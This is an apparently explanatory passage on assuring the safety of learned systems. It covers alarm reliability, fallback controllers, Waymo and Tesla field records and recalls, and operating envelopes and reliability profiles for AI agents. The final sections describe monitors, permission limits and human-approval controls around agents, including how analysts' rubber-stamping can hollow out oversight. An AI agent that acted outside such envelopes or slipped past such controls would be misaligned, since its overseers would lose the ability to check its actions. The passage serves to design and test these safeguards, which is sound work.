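| Outside the limits | 95 | 5 |
| Inside the limits | 4,995 | 94,905 |

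Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. The monitor is fairly accurate, but there are 999 times as many deliveries inside the limits as outside, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

If every alarm cancels a delivery, the company loses 4,995 good deliveries to stop 95 bad ones. If the monitor makes 20 independent checks per delivery, 64% of ordinary deliveries would trigger at least one false alarm. The manufacturer could require three alarms in a row, which would cut the false-alarm rate for any three independent checks to 1 in 8,000. But the monitor would then catch only 86% of real violations, and a minute of glare can cause three false alarms as easily as one.

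People who work with unreliable alarms learn to ignore them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were real. An operator who did the same with the drone's alarms, and couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, would act on about two of the 95 real alarms.

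It therefore makes sense to match the response to how reliable the alarm is. A rain sensor reading can justify cancelling the delivery, while an odd-looking picture might only make the drone hover for a few seconds and take another. DLR's design lights a warning lamp for the pilot and counts how many pictures the monitor has rejected in the last 30 seconds, to distinguish one bad picture from a lasting problem.

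### Switching to a simpler controller

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, a design for switching to a fallback after an alarm. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions, and a much simpler one, which engineers can check thoroughly, stands by. A small decision program monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. The safety claim depends on the simple controller and the decision program, so engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe.

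The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 uses the same structure. A safety monitor checks the output of a function that its developers could not fully verify in advance, and switches to a recovery function when the output crosses a preset threshold.

The threshold has to leave enough time to recover. Suppose the drone must stay above 20 metres and is descending at 4 metres per second, and the simple controller can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres. If the sensor and the switch together take half a second, the drone descends another 2 metres before it starts to slow, so the threshold at that speed must be at least 26 metres. A drone hovering at 21 metres isn't in the same danger, so a good threshold depends on speed as well as height.

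A drone that switches to its fallback earlier than necessary completes fewer deliveries. If it also switches back too readily, it could flip between its two controllers several times a second when it is near the threshold. To prevent this, the manufacturer might return control to the complex controller only above 30 metres. Torens and colleagues point out that the ASTM standard leaves the developer to decide when and how to switch. They also ask whether a learned component should get control back at all after it has left its ODD. If it does not, one brief gust could end the mission.

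Simplex also needs a simple controller that is good enough to keep the machine safe. Such a controller exists for height but not for detecting people, so the drone's fallback is to keep the parcel and climb away.

### Guards that need AI to perceive the world

A guard that enforces a minimum height needs only an altimeter, but one that keeps parcels from landing on people must first detect the people. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask how far to trust a guard that depends on perception. They distinguish systems whose guards need no AI, such as an aircraft that conventional navigation keeps inside a fixed area, from systems whose guards rely on AI to perceive their surroundings. A guard in the second group may calculate braking correctly and still fail because the AI did not detect a pedestrian.

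The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows how perception can fail even when the sensors work. A self-driving Uber car first detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, so it never determined where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same software's output would have had no path for her to compare with the car's planned path.

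One option is a guard simple enough to need no AI, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Engineers can verify it, but it brakes hard and late. It also deals mainly with collisions ahead, which are only some of the 37 categories into which a US study sorted 5.9 million crashes. A guard with AI perception could act earlier and more gently, but nobody can yet show that its perception is reliable enough.

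Bloomfield and Rushby propose using both an AI guard and a simple one. The AI guard, preferably with its own sensors or software, handles most dangerous situations smoothly. The simple guard acts only when everything else has failed, and the safety claim depends on it alone. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with nuclear plants, where one protective system keeps the reactor within bounds during normal running and a separate, more rigorously verified one shuts it down. The AI guard only has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to accept, and showing that takes much weaker evidence than showing that it will never fail to detect someone.

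For the delivery drone, the simple guard could be a laser scanner that blocks the release if anything at the drop point rises more than 15 centimetres above flat ground. It would not need to tell a sunbather from a garden chair. It would also block deliveries onto long grass, so the camera would steer the drone towards places where the scanner rarely has to block a release. Engineers could measure the scanner's accuracy in the ordinary way.

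This plan is convincing where a crude rule can guard against the danger, but less convincing for a car in traffic, where stopping suddenly can itself cause a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the car several simple guards, each for one small set of conditions, such as motorway driving or a traffic jam. Another component would then have to recognise which conditions apply, and they say only that it could conceivably do this reliably without AI.

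### People as the fallback

The final fallback in DLR's design, as in many others, is a human pilot. People can handle situations that designers didn't foresee, but they also sometimes fail, and a fault tree should include their failure rate like any other. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 violations and the pilot responds correctly and in time to 90% of its alarms, 14 or 15 violations still go unhandled.

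Most measurements of response time come from driving. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which people had to take over from an automated car. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People holding a phone or another device took longer.

Drone operators may respond faster or slower than drivers, but the drivers' times illustrate how a human response affects the alarm height. If an operator replaces the automatic switch in the earlier example and takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the drone descends almost 11 metres in that time, so the alarm has to sound by about 35 metres instead of 26. For an operator who takes 20 seconds, it would have to sound at 104 metres, which is above the drone's ceiling. A manufacturer that sets the alarm height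 for the average response time leaves too little time for slower operators.

An operator can respond promptly but wrongly, and one reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid who faced the same events. Adding a good monitor can therefore make operators less likely to catch the problems it misses.

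The drone is safer if it keeps its parcel and climbs unless the operator confirms the release, because it then needs no quick response. If the safety claim does depend on an operator stepping in, the manufacturer can stage alarms during ordinary shifts to measure how often the intervention fails. By the same formula as for test flights, about 300 staged alarms without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100, provided the operators don't know which alarms are drills.

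## Records of systems in service

Customers use a system in conditions that its testers did not choose, so its record in service helps check its declared limits. The fullest public record for a learned system comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On ordinary city streets, its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But they have repeatedly made mistakes around school buses and road closures, and most of those mistakes do not appear in crash rates.

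### Crash rates on city streets

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, covers the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. It compares the cars' crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

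Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a safety body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison. Such comparisons are difficult because companies had to report even light scrapes to the government, while people rarely call the police about them. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them.

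By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from Waymo's crash count, because the human rate is based on about 900,000 crashes. A count of 64 typically varies by about its square root, 8, and doubling that for 95% confidence gives a margin of 16 crashes, or a quarter of the total, in either direction.

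For rarer crashes, the interval is much wider. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists in the IIHS data, which is 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The difference is clearer in Waymo's own running count, which reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026. It lists 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 expected for human drivers. It also implies about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

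Deaths are still too rare to judge Waymo's safety by them alone. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one, so Waymo's lack of fatal crashes up to the end of 2024 is weak evidence. At the human rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes on average in 271.3 million miles, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one to show an improvement with 95% confidence. Its mileage is now close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but they assumed no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low.

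### Why a result from one area does not transfer to another

A figure like 68% compares two crash rates, and both vary by location. The table gives injury crashes per million miles from the IIHS study, which ends in 2024, and from Waymo's count to June 2026.

| City | Human drivers (IIHS) | Waymo (IIHS) | Human drivers (Waymo's count) | Waymo (Waymo's count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
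| San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 0.39 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 0 | 3.25 | 0.52 |

The two counts' different definitions of an injury crash can't explain why one human rate for San Francisco is five times the other. IIHS used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo used local data, gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and added an allowance for injury crashes unreported to the police. Without that allowance, its human rate would still be about 4.6. As a result, San Francisco shows Waymo's smallest advantage among the three biggest services in the IIHS data (76%) and its largest in Waymo's own data (90%). The cars do far better than people in both datasets, so the direction of the result seems solid, but its size depends a lot on who counts as the average driver.

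The fleet's crash rate and the human crash rate can both change in a new city. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles in a city where human drivers have 2.5, an 80% reduction. In a city where human drivers have only 1, the same fleet rate is a 50% reduction. If snow then doubles the fleet's rate but not the human one, the two rates are equal. Waymo notes that the cities in its count have no appreciable snowfall, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how much snow would raise its cars' crash rate. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

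The type of road also matters. Both comparisons exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless service did not use during the IIHS study. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled its fleet after at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A good record over tens of millions of miles on city streets could not have revealed this problem, because those miles included no freeway ramps.

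Waymo had declared freeways part of its domain, but ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that its software could not recognise when stretches of them had closed. Waymo kept its service running on surface streets, which was sensible because the evidence for surface streets was still good. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo issued another recall at the end of November 2026, covering all 4,488 vehicles, after cars entered closed freeway lanes.

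### Failures on declared streets

#### Gates and chains

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. Nobody was hurt. The report attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but does not give a count for each cause.

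Gates are common where taxis drive, so this was a failure of detection or response inside the declared conditions. It was also rare. If all 16 collisions happened in driverless operation, the rate was about one per 3 million miles, and a million-mile test would have had about a 70% chance of missing the problem. Waymo's engineers had already found it when the regulator began to ask questions. The fix had reached the whole fleet four months before Waymo decided on the recall, which shows that a software recall can be a formal record of a repair already made.

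#### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes treated a stopped car as blocking the bus and moved it.

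The cars had stopped for the buses, so they had detected them. School buses were a declared condition, and the earlier software had handled them without this error. The update had changed how two sensible rules interacted, and any tests Waymo ran before the release did not reveal the error. Waymo corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software in December.

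Some violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, Transport Topics reported in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have received the correction. A report by federal accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January 2026 that such a delay cannot explain. On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

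Here the car recognised that it was unsure and called its human fallback, who made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, so a comparison with local drivers would hardly have counted against Waymo. None of the known incidents caused a collision, so they don't change the crash rates above. The delivery drone's manufacturer would miss similar failures if it recorded only injuries, so it should also count a parcel that lands a metre from a sunbather as a failure.

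#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant, and so many requests came at once that the responses were delayed.

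Waymo had therefore planned for dark signals, and its cars could detect them, but it had apparently not tested a whole fleet meeting them together. If 1,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help every two hours, about four assistants can keep up. If a power cut makes every car need that help every five minutes, the company needs 100 assistants. Such an overload is a common-cause failure of the fallback. An operating envelope for a fleet should therefore limit how many vehicles may depend on the same people at once.

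#### Emergency crews

*Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, June 2026) reported that Texas would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight for driverless fleets after robotaxis had blocked emergency crews. Fire engines and police cordons can appear on any city street, so a company that includes a city's streets in its declared operating envelope has also included these emergency scenes. The incidents seem to reflect gaps in testing or in the cars' response, although a car might also fail to recognise an improvised cordon.

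Rivers reports that the cars in Waymo's other November 2026 recall failed to *stay* stopped for police hand signals. As with the school buses, stopping was apparently easier for them than determining when it was safe to go. An emergency plan can't correct that fault, but it can reduce the harm if it tells a fire crew how to contact the company and move the car.

### Limits that the driver has to enforce

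Waymo's software prevents passengers from sending the car outside its service area. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Its manual described automatic steering as a feature for controlled-access highways, where no traffic crosses, but the software let drivers use it on many other roads.

In May 2016, a driver in Florida died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had allowed the driver to use Autopilot on a road the system was not designed for. In 2017, the NTSB asked Tesla and other manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, another Florida driver died in a very similar crash. Tesla told the investigators that such limits do not apply to driver-assistance systems, because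 the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

A supervising driver can in principle handle whatever the system can't, so Tesla's position has some logic. But drivers who trust a system stop watching it closely. NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after identifying 467 relevant crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. It concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

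Tesla had already recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings, extra checks on drivers who use automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, and a suspension for those who repeatedly ignore the warnings. The update did not restrict automatic steering to those highways. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate, after learning of 20 crashes in cars that had received it. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

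In August 2025, a jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot ran through a T-junction and killed a woman. That October, NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving, a newer and more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision, after reports that cars had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a standard feature on new US cars in January 2026, after California's regulator had found the name misleading.

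The type of road is one of the easiest conditions for software to enforce, because a car can look it up on a map. Tesla could have prevented much of Autopilot's use outside the intended roads this way, though this would have annoyed customers who liked the feature there. Enforcement would also have made the field data more useful. Waymo's crash rate applies to the conditions in which Waymo allows its cars to drive, whereas Autopilot's crashes come from an unknown mixture of intended and unintended roads, so the total provides little evidence of how safe it is on either. But software can enforce only the limits it can detect, which is why Waymo's cars could stay within their service area and still drive into a closed ramp.

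### What a strict input limit costs patients

A limit can also be enforced too strictly. In an early example from Thailand, Google tested a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google followed its use in 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019. The software rejected photographs that were too poor to grade, as a safety engineer would want. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%.

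Many of the photographs were poor because nurses had taken them in rooms they could not darken. When the software rejected a photograph, the study's rules called for the patient to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected photographs in which they could see no disease, and some discouraged patients from taking part. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would look at the rejected photographs before any patient had to travel.

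Invented figures show how such a limit can do harm. Suppose the software refuses 210 of 1,000 patients, and 21 of those (10%) have the disease. If it graded their poor photographs anyway, it might miss 30% of the cases, or about 6 people. The limit prevents those misses but sends 189 people without the disease on an unnecessary journey. If a third of the 210 never make the journey, including 7 of the 21 with the disease, those 7 go undiagnosed, one more than if the software had graded every photograph. The limit's safety therefore depends on what happens to patients after the refusal.

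More recent results are better, but the same question remains about patients whose photographs cannot be graded. In 2025, Brant and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open on the accuracy of Google's system in routine use at 45 sites in southern India. Eye doctors in the United States regraded the photographs of a random sample of about 1% of the patients. The software detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of patients without severe disease. Those figures cover only the 3,941 patients, out of 4,537, whose photographs the doctors could grade, and the other 13% still needed an answer.

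### Weaknesses of field data

#### Missing reports

In the United States, more than half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries go unreported to the police, according to figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. Comparing driverless cars' crashes with the human crashes in police records would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are, and each correction involves judgement. Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

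Companies can also withhold information. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies other than Waymo do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. This comparison can show that one kind of crash makes up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but not whether the company crashes often.

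#### Easy conditions

A company chooses where and when its system operates, so it can improve the system's record by choosing easier conditions. About 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's cars were not driving only in easy conditions. These are shares of crashes, not miles, so they don't show how much easier Waymo's driving was.

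Some selection effects are less obvious. When Waymo suspended its service during the power cut, its cars stopped adding miles in the worst conditions of the year, while many people kept driving. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which lowers the injury count regardless of how well the cars drive. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount. This is a good defense of the overall result, but the exact injury figure still partly reflects the empty seats.

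#### Software that changes during the count

Waymo's 271.3 million miles span years of driving on different software versions. The company argues that this is normal in vehicle research, where studies of automatic braking pool several manufacturers' systems, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. Both points are fair when judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but someone deciding whether to ride tomorrow wants to know how safe the current version is.

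A crash rate pooled across software releases can hide a faulty one. Waymo's total was 170.7 million miles in December 2025 and grew by about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, two weeks of driving would normally produce about five. If a faulty release doubled the rate for two weeks, the five extra crashes would raise the number of injury crashes since the service began by less than 3%. Publishing crashes and miles for each release would help, but ten crashes when five are expected would be only just distinguishable from chance.

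## Operating envelopes for language models and agents

Waymo's cars all do one job, so the company can at least name the streets where they drive. A language model can be used for many jobs, and the company that trained it may not know what they are. One customer uses it to answer questions about library opening hours, while another uses the same model to summarise medical letters.

Khlaaf, who also criticised the way AI developers borrow fault analysis, argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model unless its use is stated. Suppose a model that summarises letters leaves an important sentence out of one summary in 200. That sentence might be a complaint about a late parcel if the model works for a bookshop, or an allergy to penicillin if it works for a hospital. The error rate is the same, and no test of the model alone would reveal the difference in risk. Aviation regulators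 approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore thinks it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a model for every conceivable task.

Developers can reasonably answer that their customers pay for generality. Most uses that nobody listed are harmless, and approving each one separately would cost far more than the harm it prevented. Some dangers also depend very little on the stated use. A model that can break into computers is dangerous whether the customer calls it a tutor or a coding assistant, and a criminal will state a false use. It makes sense to test the model itself for dangers like these.

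A tester can raise the delivery drone in steps, but text has no comparable scale. "Do not close the account" and "Do now close the account" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different 20-word messages, and although most are nonsense, the rest are too many to test one by one. The problem is worse for agents, which use a model to take actions through software tools, often over many steps. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that the possible failures of such agents are open-ended, so nobody can list them all at the design stage.

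Khlaaf seems right about harms that depend on how a model is used, and the developers seem right about harms that come with the model wherever it is deployed. A bank that wants an agent to investigate suspicious payments has to assess that use, even if the model did well in its developer's tests.

### Describing a use without a map or a thermometer

Khlaaf's proposal is to extend the operational design domain (ODD) from cars to AI systems in general. The categories for a car, such as roads and weather, give way to five others:

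- the application, such as law or health;
- the users and other people involved, including those who label the training data;
- the attack surface, meaning the part of the system through which harm can enter, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability;
- the assets at stake, such as money, data or equipment.

An assessor chooses an application and looks for hazards by working through combinations of the person involved, attack surface, protected characteristic and asset. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training pictures include too few people with darker skin. Here the application is health, the person involved is the end user, the attack surface is training data, the protected characteristic is race and the asset is data. The assessor then rates the hazard's severity and likelihood, proposes a remedy,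 and rates the hazard again.

The categories are useful for considering who might get hurt. They are much less useful for finding where safe use ends, because their values are names, such as journalism and law, which testers can't vary in small steps. Khlaaf's sample lists also produce several thousand combinations for a single application. The paper leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard.

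Another approach is to take the structure from the subject matter. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) starts from an ontology, a formal map of a field's concepts and how they relate. Its example is a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. Experts start with the requirement that the chatbot's answers must not increase the risk of transmission, then break it into yes-or-no criteria that a reader can check. One criterion is that the chatbot must ask whether someone has had a vaccine if it hasn't been told.

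Experts weight each criterion by how bad a failure would be, and coverage is the share of the total weight that the tested criteria carry. Suppose asking about vaccination has a weight of 6, declining questions about other diseases has 3, and asking for the patient's name has 1. Testing only the last two covers two-thirds of the criteria but 40% of the weight.

This makes the claim countable, but one test of a criterion is little evidence of how a chatbot will respond to the thousands of ways a person might raise the subject. A chatbot that asks about vaccination after a clearly worded test question may not ask when a frightened parent writes three paragraphs and mentions the rash only in the last line.

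### An envelope made of permissions and rules

Agents are in one way easier to limit than chatbots, because they have far fewer possible actions than possible inputs. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an agent's operational envelope as five things and illustrates it with an agent that does compliance work for a US financial technology company.

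| Part of the envelope | In the example |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Flag suspicious transactions, file reports with the authorities and escalate cases, but not approve loans or make trades |
| Domain | Money laundering, identity checks and sanctions |
| Safety properties | Never tell customers about a suspicious-activity report on them; always verify identity before opening an account's records |
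| Rules | The relevant US regulations and official guidance |
| Autonomy level | Act alone within these bounds, and escalate when unsure |

That autonomy level is the third of four. The agent only makes suggestions at the lowest level, needs a person to approve its plan at the second, and works alone and reports afterwards at the highest. Luong Tuan and Sanyal require more tests and a higher pass mark at each level.

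A run stays inside the envelope only if every step uses a permitted action, remains in the domain, and satisfies every safety property and rule. This is hard to achieve on long tasks. If each step has a 99.9% chance of complying, independently of the others, a run of 50 steps has a 95% chance of staying inside the envelope, and a run of 200 steps has only an 82% chance.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal propose generating the tests from an ontology of the industry. Each regulation yields at least one case in which the agent should apply it and one in which the agent should detect a violation. When a regulation sets a numerical threshold, it gives a text-based system a natural scale, and the tests include extra cases on either side. For example, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the tests might include deposits of $9,999 and $10,001.

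Other operating conditions, such as accents in names, are easier to overlook. Luong Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, meaning alongside the real process. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule for converting names had dropped the Vietnamese accents. Simulated tests then exposed the faulty rule.

After testing, the agent would receive a signed certificate naming the exact versions of its code, model and ontology. Changing any of them would invalidate the certificate. An agent that passes at least 95% of its tests would be allowed into service, one that passes between 80% and 95% would need a person's approval, and one that passes less than 80% would be barred from service.

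This pass mark fits badly with the strict definition of a compliant run. An agent that fails 40 of 1,000 tests scores 96% and gets its certificate, even if it told a suspect about a report in all 40 failures. Luong Tuan and Sanyal describe the thresholds as illustrative and have not yet compared them with accident rates in service.

### What the pilot study measured

Luong Tuan and Sanyal compared their method of writing tests with three others. The plain method gave a language model only the agent's role and industry. The persona-based method combined each of five invented types of user with each of six types of situation. The third method supplied eight text extracts from the ontology. Their own method supplied the ontology with its structure intact, except for 30% of the regulatory constraints, which they withheld. They ran each method three times in each of five settings, which covered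 finance, insurance, healthcare and banking in the United States or Vietnam. Each run produced 30 scenarios, for a total of 1,800.

They then checked how many of 125 regulatory requirements at least one scenario tested. The ontology method covered 48.3% and the persona-based method 33.1%, a statistically significant difference. The plain method covered about 41% and the text extracts about 45%, but the ontology method's lead over these two was not significant after correction for three comparisons. The lead over the plain method missed the usual 0.05 threshold even before the correction, which tripled its p-value from about 0.08 to 0.243.

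The scenarios from the ontology scored 4.77 out of 5 for industry specificity, against 4.53 to 4.62 for the other methods. This gain is statistically significant but far below the one-point difference chosen beforehand as large enough to matter in practice.

The study also planted 25 faults in agents to see how many the tests would detect. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the scenarios, the ontology method's tests detected 40% of the faults, the lowest share of the four, and the text extracts' tests detected the highest, 57%. When two other models wrote the scenarios, the ontology method's tests detected 51% and 56%. With so few faults, much of this variation could be due to chance.

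These figures all measure the test scenarios. The 48.3% is the share of requirements that the scenarios tested, and it would be the same even if an agent violated every one of those requirements. The study did not measure how often agents cause harm in use, or whether certified agents cause less. Its best method also fell well short of the 95% coverage that the proposed certificate requires.

The evaluation was not fully independent either. Luong Tuan founded the company that develops the platform behind the method, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist used to score it. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged scenarios it had written, although the lead over the persona-based method persisted, at 11 and 14 percentage points, when the other two models wrote the scenarios. The study is therefore decent evidence that inventing personas is a poor way to cover regulations, but weak evidence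 that a company needs an ontology to do better.

### A reliability claim that can expire

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different document, called a profile. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that regulates national banks. A profile contains the claim that one particular agent works reliably for a specified autonomy tier, ODD, set of action classes and control envelope, the paper's term for the safeguards around the agent.

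The tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and must reach a tested safe state if something goes wrong. The twelve classes of action run roughly from harmless to irreversible. Reading a file is in the first class, moving money is in the ninth, and creating more agents is in the last.

One of their examples is an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering at a retail bank.

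| Part of the claim | What the bank claims | What would show the claim to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2: the agent recommends an outcome, and an analyst approves it before the bank acts | The log shows analysts approving recommendations by reflex |
| ODD | Alerts about customers who split up deposits to avoid reporting, or who move money on very quickly | The agent carries on with a case of laundering through trade |
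| Actions | Read, analyse, draft and recommend, but not close a case, freeze an account, file a report or contact a customer | The agent's login allows it to close a case |
| Control envelope | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, and a record that preserves the evidence | A control exists in the documents but not in the running system |

For Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, without running anything. This can reveal conflicts, such as a policy that allows read-only access when the agent's login can also write. For Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. For a riskier agent, it can pay an independent assessor to repeat the tests, which is Level 3. The whole profile gets the lowest level reached by any of its four parts. If an outsider has verified the agent's actions but the bank has only asserted the agent's autonomy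 tier, the profile is at Level 1.

Some conditions are pass-or-fail, whatever the average score. In the example, the agent must never attempt to file a report or contact a customer, and it must not invent facts in a draft. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's certificate has no such rule, so an agent that fails these conditions could still earn the certificate with the same results.

The autonomy tier may be the hardest part to support. An analyst who approves 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has an average of 96 seconds for each. If analysts have almost no logged edits or rejections, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, where a person steps in only when the system prompts them. They suggest occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation, blocked from taking effect, to see whether the analyst catches it. If the analyst caught all 60 of 60 planted mistakes, the formula for failure-free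 tests would support a claimed miss rate of about 5%.

A drone can measure its altitude before takeoff, but the banking agent may find out that a case involves laundering through trade only after it has done most of the investigation. It therefore has to recognise partway through that the case is outside its ODD, and stop. Hsu and colleagues require the bank to test this ability.

The claim lasts one month, or less if the bank materially changes the model, tools, kinds of alert or controls. It does not hold if the agent operates outside any of the four parts. When the model's supplier releases a new version, the bank suspends the profile and tests again.

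The less time a model version is in use, the less evidence the bank can gather about its failure rate. If the agent handles 3,000 alerts in a month without a serious mistake, the bank can claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. A monthly model update would restart the count, as retraining does for the drone's detector, so the bank might never be able to claim a lower rate.

Hsu and colleagues circulated the proposal as a draft for comment and have not yet compiled profiles for real agents. They don't know how often two reviewers would assign the same agent to the same tier.

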